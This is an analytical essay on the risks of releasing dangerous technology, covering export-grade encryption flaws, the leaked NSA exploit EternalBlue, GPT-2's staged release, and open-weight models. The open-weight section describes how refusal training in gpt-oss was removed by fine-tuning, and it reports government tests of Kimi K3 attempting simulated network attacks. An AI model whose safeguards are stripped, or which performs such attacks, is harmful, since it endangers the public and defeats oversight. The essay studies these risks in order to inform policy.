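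Logjam followed in May 2015. It affected Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers use a large prime number to agree on a secret over an open line. The export version used primes of at most 512 bits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) traces the weakness to the design of TLS itself. The server signed its half of the exchange, but the signature did not cover which method it had chosen. An interceptor could therefore pass off a weak exchange as a normal one, even to a browser that would never have asked for a weak one.

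Most of the computation needed to break such an exchange depends only on the prime, and two primes accounted for 92% of the vulnerable sites among the million most popular. Adrian and colleagues spent a week of computing on each prime, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. In March 2015 they scanned the million most popular domains and all public IPv4 addresses. Of the 539,000 popular sites that offered HTTPS, 8.4% supported the export method. For servers with trusted certificates, the paper gives 3.4% in one place and 4.9% in another.

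DROWN, an attack announced in March 2016, exploited the 40-bit message keys. Some servers still answered requests in SSLv2, a 1995 version of the protocol that modern browsers had abandoned, and many used the same private key for SSLv2 as for modern connections. An attacker could gradually unlock a recorded modern connection by sending the server specially altered messages through SSLv2 and searching the 40-bit keys that protected its replies. Aviram and colleagues did this in under eight hours for $440, and could expect to unlock about one in every thousand connections they recorded. Visitors could not protect themselves by updating their browsers, because the fault lay entirely with the servers.

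Aviram and colleagues scanned web and email servers in January and February 2016. Of about 35 million HTTPS servers, 17% supported SSLv2. The share at risk rose to 33% when they included servers that shared a private key with another machine that supported SSLv2. A well-maintained website could therefore be exposed through an old mail server that used the same key.

| Weakness | Component weakened for export | All HTTPS servers | With trusted certificates | Among the top million domains |
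|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | RSA keys | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | Diffie-Hellman primes | Not reported | 3.4% or 4.9% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | Message keys | 33% | 22% | 25% |

### Weighing the intelligence gained against the damage

The National Research Council thought the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide by more than a trivial amount. American companies dominated the software market, and foreign rivals had not filled the gap. It is quite possible that intelligence agencies read messages that software would otherwise have encrypted automatically, and that some of them mattered a great deal.

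It is hard to say how many intelligence successes the export controls made possible, partly because agencies keep their successes secret. Americans were free to encrypt their messages and most did not, so much foreign traffic would probably have stayed readable without the controls. Agencies also had other ways to read encrypted traffic. Adrian and colleagues argue that leaked documents are consistent with the National Security Agency having broken 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman, which was never an export-grade method. Even someone with full access to the agency's files would struggle to tell which intelligence depended on the export rules.

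The harm is also uncertain. The scans counted vulnerable servers, not stolen passwords, and the team that found DROWN knew of no earlier attack that had used it. Virus Bulletin considered FREAK of little use to ordinary criminals, who can rarely get between a browser and a website, but cheap and useful for state-backed spies. Those spies could work for any state, including the ones whose messages the controls were meant to keep readable.

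The 40-bit limit is hard to defend after 1995, when a researcher in France broke a 40-bit message in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. From then on, the limit left customers open to attackers much less capable than the National Security Agency. The case for controls is stronger for earlier years, when such a search was expensive.

Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, blames the export rules for weakening protocols so badly that even people using modern encryption were at risk. The rules were certainly why the weak methods existed, but software makers had 15 years to remove those methods. The attacks also depended on browser bugs, a design flaw in TLS and administrators who reused keys. SSLv2 had serious flaws besides its export ciphers.

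The damage outlasted the controls because the government let companies export encryption only if it was weak. Companies therefore built weak methods into software that the whole world went on to use, and when the government changed the rules in 2000, it did not require anyone to remove those methods. If it had refused all export licences, foreign customers would have lost more at the time, but companies would have had no reason to build in weak encryption.

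A comparison of releasing now with waiting should therefore include any harm that continues after a restriction ends. In the earlier worked example, lasting harm of more than 4.5 units would have made releasing now better than waiting.

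## EternalBlue: a secret hacking tool that leaked

Whereas the encryption rules led companies to build weak products, EternalBlue exploited a weakness that was already in Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found the weakness and did not tell Microsoft, which could have fixed it. The agency used EternalBlue to break into foreign computers for more than five years. Then the tool leaked, and North Korean and Russian hackers used it to do billions of dollars of damage.

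A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the software should prevent, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of one. EternalBlue was an exploit for a vulnerability in SMBv1, an old part of Windows that lets computers share files and printers. The vulnerability was at first a zero-day, meaning it had no public fix. According to Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the notice that accompanied the eventual patch, an attacker could run programs on another computer by sending it specially made messages. The victim did not have to click on anything, so a malicious program could use the flaw to copy itself from machine to machine.

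The best account of the tool's history is the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprinted Washington Post story. One former NSA employee compared using EternalBlue to "fishing with dynamite". Early versions often crashed the target computer, so a senior supervisor had to approve each use. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft. A former employee said a target who noticed the tool could have turned it on the United States, where the entire Defense Department was vulnerable.

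### From the theft to the attacks

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools for breaking into equipment made by Cisco and Fortinet. Some officials suspected a leaker like Edward Snowden and others suspected Russian hackers, but Fortune (2016) reported that the leaders of the investigation doubted both explanations. The tools matched some that a former contractor, Harold Martin, had taken from the agency. Martin had allegedly copied nearly all of its hacking tools, but prosecutors never accused him of passing them on. The public still does not know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

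Obama administration officials judged that the exploits had already lost much of their intelligence value and decided that the NSA should warn the affected companies. The agency told Microsoft about the EternalBlue flaw after learning of the theft, but has not said when. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. Two days later, the US government's computer emergency team urged people to install it (CISA, *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability*, 2017). The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

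WannaCry began spreading on 12 May. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom, disrupting British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and Brazilian tax offices. A British researcher halted the first version that day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The US government later blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not get their files back by paying. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had hidden it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through company networks to offices around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers.

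| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Days after the patch | 59 | 105 |
| Computers infected | More than 300,000 | No reliable worldwide count |
| Countries | At least 150 | About 65 |
| Estimated losses | Hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion | About $10 billion |
| How it spread | EternalBlue | EternalBlue, a related NSA exploit and stolen passwords |

The WannaCry counts come from SC Magazine and Fortune (2017). The loss figures are much less certain. The $4 billion figure is an early estimate by Cyence, which models cyber risk. The NotPetya figure comes from a White House assessment. Britain's health department put the cost of WannaCry to the National Health Service at £92 million.

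### Why the patch did not prevent the damage

If the NSA had reported the flaw when the agency began using it, Microsoft could have fixed it about five years earlier. By 2017 the fix would have reached most computers in use, including many that ran Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. Keeping the flaw secret left far more machines exposed, but did not by itself give anyone else a way to attack them.

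The theft gave other hackers a finished exploit that even a novice could use. Without it, skilled attackers could still have compared Windows before and after the March patch, found the flaw and written their own exploit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), studied a collection of exploits and found that expert developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The leak saved experts a few weeks of work, but less skilled criminals might never have been able to build the exploit themselves.

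Late patching was the biggest factor in WannaCry's spread. Kaspersky, a security company, reported that about 98% of the infected computers it saw ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched two months before the attack. Organisations often delay updates because they need to test them first or cannot interrupt the machines that need them. Windows XP users, however, did not get a free patch from Microsoft until WannaCry had started to spread.

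The patch was less effective against NotPetya, which also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to other computers. One infected machine could therefore spread NotPetya to patched machines on the same network.

The patch probably prevented a great deal of damage, though nobody can say exactly how much. Without the NSA's warning, the Shadow Brokers might have published EternalBlue when no fix existed, leaving even well-maintained computers open to attack. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, argued that the disclosure process had worked but that no senior official had told the world how serious the flaw was. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reported that the agency warned Microsoft but not the public. Before the leak, the NSA had some reason to stay quiet, because a public warning could have shown other attackers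 which flaw to look for. After the leak on 14 April, that reason had largely disappeared, and the agency still had four weeks to warn the public before WannaCry.

The NSA could not recover the years when users would have been installing a patch. Keeping the flaw secret had seemed reversible because the agency could report it to Microsoft at any time.

### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

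For years the NSA alone decided whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. In spring 2014 the Obama administration began a new review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which also involved agencies such as the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different parts of government.

The White House published the rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board with members from across the government. The board considers how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether users would install a patch, and what intelligence the government would lose by reporting it. Members vote if they cannot agree. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year, but it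 has no deadline for reporting the flaw. Private researchers, by contrast, usually give software makers a deadline. The government can also keep some flaws out of the process because of agreements with the companies or foreign governments that supplied them.

Intelligence officials defend keeping some software flaws secret because they need a way into the computers of foreign governments and terrorists. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that reporting them all would be "unilateral disarmament", since rivals would go on using the flaws they had found. Keith Alexander, who ran the agency until 2014, said that it reported about 90% of the flaws it discovered. But the other 10% may include the most dangerous ones, because a flaw in software that almost everyone uses gives access to the most targets and also puts the most people at risk.

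Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused governments of "stockpiling" flaws they could not protect, and compared the leak to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) objects that the NSA seems to have turned to the review process only when it could no longer stop the tool from getting out. By then, the agency had little to lose by reporting the flaw. This criticism is persuasive for EternalBlue, because the agency knew how much damage the tool could do and had already suffered serious security breaches. It doesn't show that the NSA should report every flaw, since an exploit for a rare piece of military equipment would give criminals much less to attack.

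### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret is much more dangerous if other people are likely to find it. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how likely that is.

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from a private group whose members included former government hackers. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and governments used many of the group's products. Three analysts searched public databases, mailing lists and other sources for disclosures of each flaw by others. Others had found and disclosed 0.87% of the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year and about 40% over the full 14 years. The 127 exploits with complete dates had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months.

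Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used bug reports for the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two separate parties had reported it. They looked mainly at serious flaws:

| Software | Flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
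| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are revised figures. The original version gave rates of 15% to 20% a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. It also suggested that rediscovery of US government secrets could account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier (2017) withdrew that claim, which they called a thought experiment, in *What You See Is What You Get*. In the original version, they had also counted repeat reports from the same person, and from Google's automatic testing system, as independent discoveries.

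Ablon and Bogart's sample is closer to what an intelligence agency would keep, but it is small, and nobody else can check it because it is secret. Herr and colleagues had more data, but their sample includes flaws that a spy might never use. Their method probably misses some rediscoveries, because few people report a flaw once a patch is public. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

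The two results may be closer than they look. Ablon and Bogart's model assumes that an exploit faces the same risk of discovery throughout its life. With an average life of 6.9 years, about 13.5% of exploits should be discovered each year, which is more than twice their headline rate of 5.76% and close to the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues found. RAND's 6.9-year and 5.76% figures come from different subsets of the exploits, and the 5.76% is a median, so a few years with many discoveries have little effect on it.

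To see why the rate matters, suppose that keeping a flaw for another year brings intelligence worth 1 unit. If someone else finds it during that year, they do some amount of harm that reporting the flaw would have prevented. Keeping it is worthwhile only if the expected harm is less than 1 unit. The following table treats each published rate as a constant yearly chance of rediscovery:

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Greatest harm that would justify keeping the flaw | Chance of rediscovery within five years |
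|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (Ablon and Bogart) | 17.4 units | 26% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all software) | 7.9 units | 49% |
| 21.9% (Herr and colleagues, Android) | 4.6 units | 71% |

Herr similarly concluded in CyberScoop that if rediscovery is this common, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine their reasons for keeping them more closely. Ablon and Bogart saw arguments on both sides. A low rediscovery rate could mean that flaws are very hard to find, or that software contains so many that fixing one gives users little extra protection, and either would support keeping them. But even a low rate may be too high where the harm could be severe.

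Neither study could measure the most important danger, that a hostile group will find a flaw and keep it secret, because both counted only discoveries that somebody reported or made public. Honest researchers make many of those discoveries, and their reports usually lead to a patch, so the agency loses its tool but the public is safer.

EternalBlue also shows that the rediscovery rate alone does not measure the full risk of keeping an exploit secret. Adding a 5% yearly chance of theft to Ablon and Bogart's rate would lower the greatest acceptable harm from 17.4 units to about 9.5. Exploits stored together can all be stolen at once. Using an exploit can also reveal it. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Symantec thought the group had probably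 rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack.

### How AI may raise the rate

AI models can now search code cheaply for flaws, including ones that people have overlooked for years. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched the core of Windows. The main test produced 110 findings but only 70 different defects, because the models often found the same ones. For 77 of the findings, at least one other model had examined the same code by the same stage of its search, so better models might find the same flaws more often. However, the models found only 58 of 228 known flaws that already had fixes.

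*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether cheaper models could find flaws that AI had already discovered. Ten models, each making four attempts, together found 84 of the 95 flaws. Three inexpensive models together found 70 for $66. This suggests that a flaw one AI system has found may not stay secret for long if others search the same code. The results don't give a yearly rediscovery rate, because the test covered flaws that AI had already found.

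Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is already changing how quickly people find and exploit flaws. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) writes that as software makers find and fix more flaws, intelligence agencies may lose exploits they had expected to use for years. That weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret, because it is likely to be useful for less time and others are more likely to get hold of it. Agencies also lose less by reporting a flaw if they can use AI to find replacements.

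Michael Daniel, who oversaw the Vulnerabilities Equities Process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret because AI will uncover so many. If officials debate flaws one at a time, an AI model in another country could find the same flaw before they reach a decision.

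## GPT-2: releasing a language model in stages

The NSA told nobody about EternalBlue until it had lost control of it. On 14 February 2019, by contrast, OpenAI publicly described what its language model GPT-2 could do and said it would release only a much smaller version. Over the next nine months it released three larger versions, ending with the full model.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for a page. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half its attempts were reasonable when the topic was common online, such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. According to VentureBeat, it set records on seven of eight standard tests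 without any training on material made for them. On one, which asks for the last word of a passage, it was right 63% of the time. The previous record was 59%, and people score above 95%.

OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). It published a technical paper, a model with 124 million parameters and the code for generating text from it, but kept back the larger models, the training code and the dataset. This broke with custom because, as Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, AI researchers expect each other to share their software so that others can check the results and build on them.

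### Four sizes in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI did not mention stages and said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model, and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
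| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First release report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days from the announcement to the full weights.

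Developers now often use "staged release" to mean gradually giving more people access to a model that stays on the company's computers. With GPT-2, OpenAI instead released a more capable model to everyone at each stage. Anyone could download the weights of the 774-million-parameter version, so if people had misused it, OpenAI could only have withheld the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

OpenAI therefore had to use the pauses to gather information before each release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, say that OpenAI wanted to learn from smaller models what larger ones might do, and to give researchers and the public time to prepare. In May the company listed factors it was considering, including how much human help each model needed to produce coherent text, how soon others might build something similar, and how many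 people wanted to use the model for good purposes. It never said what result would make it stop. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plans, but again set no threshold.

### How convincing was the text?

OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to the larger models. Two studied bias in GPT-2's output and ways of detecting text it had generated. The other two, Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, looked more directly at misuse.

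Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first tested GPT-2 as a propagandist might use it. They gave three sizes of the model the opening of a real *New York Times* article, generated 20 continuations with each, and selected the three or four most readable by hand. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time, and those of the two larger models about 75% of the time. In one group that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles.

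A second study removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of 10:

| Model | Average credibility | Gain over the next smaller model tested |
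|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The last gain was not statistically significant. Some readers called their story fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written it. One reader noticed that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

OpenAI said the small final gain made it more inclined to release the full model. That reasoning has two weaknesses. First, a propagandist can discard bad stories, so the best ones matter more than the average. The largest model's best stories scored higher, with 19 out of 200 readers giving it full marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. Second, OpenAI measured the last step against a model it had already published in August. Compared with the 355-million-parameter model, the full one gained 0.84. A developer that compares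 each stage only with the previous one can approve many small steps without ever considering their total.

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at Middlebury trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist. They prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed the last sentence of its answer back in three times, and joined the results, producing about 50 such texts per version. Each version soon picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and a program that sorted the texts by topic could largely separate the four ideologies. Among the lapses, the white supremacist version at one point argued against Christianity, apparently because one of its source manifestos set out opponents' arguments in order to answer them.

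This showed that extremists could cheaply produce propaganda in their own style, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone or that extremists were short of writers. The Middlebury team planned a survey to see whether readers could tell the generated texts from real ones.

### Could anyone detect it?

OpenAI's simple detector from May looked only at which words and word pairs a text contained. When half the samples were written by people and half by GPT-2, it classified 88% correctly for the smallest model but 74% for the largest. Its accuracy on the largest model rose to 93% when that model chose each word from only the 40 most likely. By November OpenAI had a detector based on another language model, RoBERTa, that was right about 95% of the time on text from the full GPT-2. But a detector trained on text produced with one method of choosing words could do no better than chance on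 text produced with another.

Even 95% accuracy is too low for a website to rely on. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of a million posts, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, which would reduce that share to about one in eleven.

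Further training made detection harder still. The Middlebury team found that a detector called Grover missed most of the extremist texts, but it almost never labelled human writing as machine-generated. The team therefore argued that if Grover flagged even one or two per cent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators would have good reason to examine the whole network. Solaiman and colleagues also expected websites to rely on other clues, such as how fast an account posts and which accounts share an internet address.

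### Students rebuild the model

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained his own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. Leahy (2019) reports in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and that Google lent him the processors for free. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

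Leahy withheld his model after talking to other researchers. It also turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. His *Addendum* compares the two on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On the test of final words, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model scored 109.5. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and blamed the gap on differences in how he had set up the training.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, replicated GPT-2 in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the work took about $50,000 of computing, which Google provided. They adapted the published code of Grover, a model that can both write and detect fake news, and rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on most tests, and they published the weights. They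 argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

A comparable model was therefore public about six months after OpenAI's announcement, and more than two months before OpenAI released its own. Withholding GPT-2 delayed access to such a model by six months at most, and by less for well-funded groups. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. The delay mainly affected people without the skill or computing power to build their own. They were also the most likely to go wrong because of missing details, as Leahy did.

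OpenAI had made replication easier. Its paper showed that the method worked and explained roughly how, and the Brown students used a component that OpenAI had released with the small models. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy could no longer work once OpenAI had described the model. The cost of replication then fell quickly. By 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could reproduce GPT-2 in a day for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

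### Publicity stunt or rehearsal?

Many people in the field accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The accusation is hard to test, because an honest warning would have produced much the same headlines. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums after the announcement and attributed this to the press coverage, though the discussion had declined by mid-May.

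Academics complained that they could not check OpenAI's results or study the model's flaws. The partnerships helped only a few of them. Partners had to give OpenAI a manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher and could not publish without its written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. OpenAI limited its own liability but not its partners'. The Brown students say they tried several times to reach the GPT-2 team with questions but could not. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral body choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not have to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

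The most serious objection was that OpenAI had little evidence of danger when it made the decision. In February it published hand-picked samples, but studies of whether they fooled readers, or whether using GPT-2 would be cheaper than paying people to write, came only later. A day after the announcement, the fast.ai essay *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release. It argued that judging misuse takes people from several disciplines who know the history of related fields, though it did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

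OpenAI's announcement called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The company argued that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing dangerous work, as biologists and security researchers already did, and it wanted to start the discussion early. It makes sense to practise on a model whose misuse would probably be survivable. By November other groups had released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

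The experiment had mixed results. The makers of Grover also released their model in steps, and the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. But the practice did not last in this form. When OpenAI announced its gpt-oss models in 2025, it released the weights the same day. There was also a risk that people would take the next warning less seriously. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) covered the final model's release with a joke about the original warning.

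### A wrong forecast or a bad decision?

Jack Clark helped plan the release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Looking back on the forecast in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, he says that people who worry about AI tend to be right about what will happen but have a poor record on when, on what scale and how severely. He calls this a big problem when they use imagined future risks to justify policy now. OpenAI could lift its own restriction whenever it chose, but Clark warns that governments rarely give back powers once they have them.

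A decision can be sound even if the forecast behind it turns out wrong. In the earlier worked example, waiting was the best choice even though the technology was safe 19 times out of 20. OpenAI's decision has to be judged on what it knew in February and what people lost through the delay. They lost fairly little, since they could already build writing aids, code completion and games with the smaller models, although researchers lost more. But OpenAI never said how likely or how large the harm might be, so nobody can check its reasoning. A short delay to study the model was defensible. By September, people could download a substitute, so further waiting protected hardly anyone.

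OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". This is very weak evidence about whether the full model would have been dangerous in February, because the public did not have it. One would expect the same finding if GPT-2 was harmless, if withholding the full model worked, or if misuse went unnoticed.

OpenAI watched public forums, where amateurs talk, so finding no misuse was more reassuring about amateurs than about governments. Suppose there was a 20% chance that amateurs were misusing the model, and an 80% chance that OpenAI would have noticed if they were. Finding nothing should lower the 20% to about 5%. If OpenAI had only a 5% chance of noticing a government's secret programme, finding nothing would lower the same 20% to just over 19%. Solaiman and colleagues similarly concluded that less skilled groups were a less immediate threat than they had thought,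 but said they could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

Even an amateur could pass off GPT-2's text as human writing without being noticed. In late October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 public comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho and submitted them to a US government website as an experiment. They made up more than half of the comments on the proposal. Weiss then told officials what he had done and withdrew them.

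## Open-weight models: releases that cannot be recalled

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish another language model's weights for almost six years. Before it released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model by training copies to be as dangerous as possible. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered a much larger model, Kimi K3, as a hosted service for eleven days, then published its weights on 27 July 2026 and, like OpenAI, cannot recall them.

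### Why safeguards do not survive publication

A hosted model's filters run on its provider's computers, so people who download a model get only the safeguards in its weights, mainly its training to refuse harmful requests. That training changed the weights, the same numbers that store everything else the model has learned, and anyone who downloads them can change them again.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI removed the safeguards from its own model, gpt-oss, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They found that the model could still answer difficult science questions. Most attackers would not need to do this themselves, because one person can remove the safeguards and share the result. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever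 be safe?*, report that hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident while training a model for a harmless purpose.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. Researchers are also trying to design weights that resist retraining, but *Beyond the Binary* describes these methods as early-stage.

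### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had skilled engineers, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

After removing the refusals, they trained one copy for biology and another for hacking. The biology training covered web searching and questions about laboratory work, including finding deliberate errors in written procedures. The hacking training used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

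OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, its own hosted model. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was probably below that level too.

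The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open model did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. The exception was a new test, on which even the ordinary gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models. That test was based on procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories.

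The extra training made little difference to hacking ability. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures had general causes, such as giving up on a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

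OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method. The company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

This was much better evidence than OpenAI had when it withheld GPT-2, but it had limits. Most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The hacking copy was not trained on newly discovered flaws in real software, and more elaborate tools might have improved its results. Attackers can also keep the weights and apply methods that did not exist in 2025.

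The comparison with o3 may also understate the marginal risk. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what attackers could already get by tricking the hosted model. This assumes that the hosted model's safeguards stop nobody. If they stop some attackers, publishing a model of similar ability adds more risk than the scores suggest.

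### Kimi K3: downloadable but hard to run

| | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of weights | 5 August 2025 | 27 July 2026 |
| Hosted access first | No | 11 days |
| Parameters | 117 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Size of download | 65 gigabytes | 1.56 terabytes |
| Suggested hardware | One processor with 80 gigabytes of memory | At least 64 processors |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | Moonshot's own, with conditions for some businesses |

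Willison (2026) gives the size of the K3 download in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and Commey gives the hardware recommendation. The earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 implies a price of about $25,000 per processor, so 64 processors would cost about $1.6 million. A hospital could run gpt-oss on a single processor, but to use K3 it would probably have to rent machines or pay another company for access. It would then lose some of the privacy and control that make open weights attractive. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that some companies selling access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

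These hardware needs limit who can use K3, but they don't favour defenders. A government's hackers can get 64 processors more easily than a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. The barrier will also fall as chips get cheaper and people make smaller versions of the model, and Moonshot cannot raise it again.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports dozens of scores for coding, office work and vision, but no equivalent of OpenAI's adversarial training. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did test the model's hacking ability. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

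In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The best models used about 20 of them to run their own code, but K3 never managed to.

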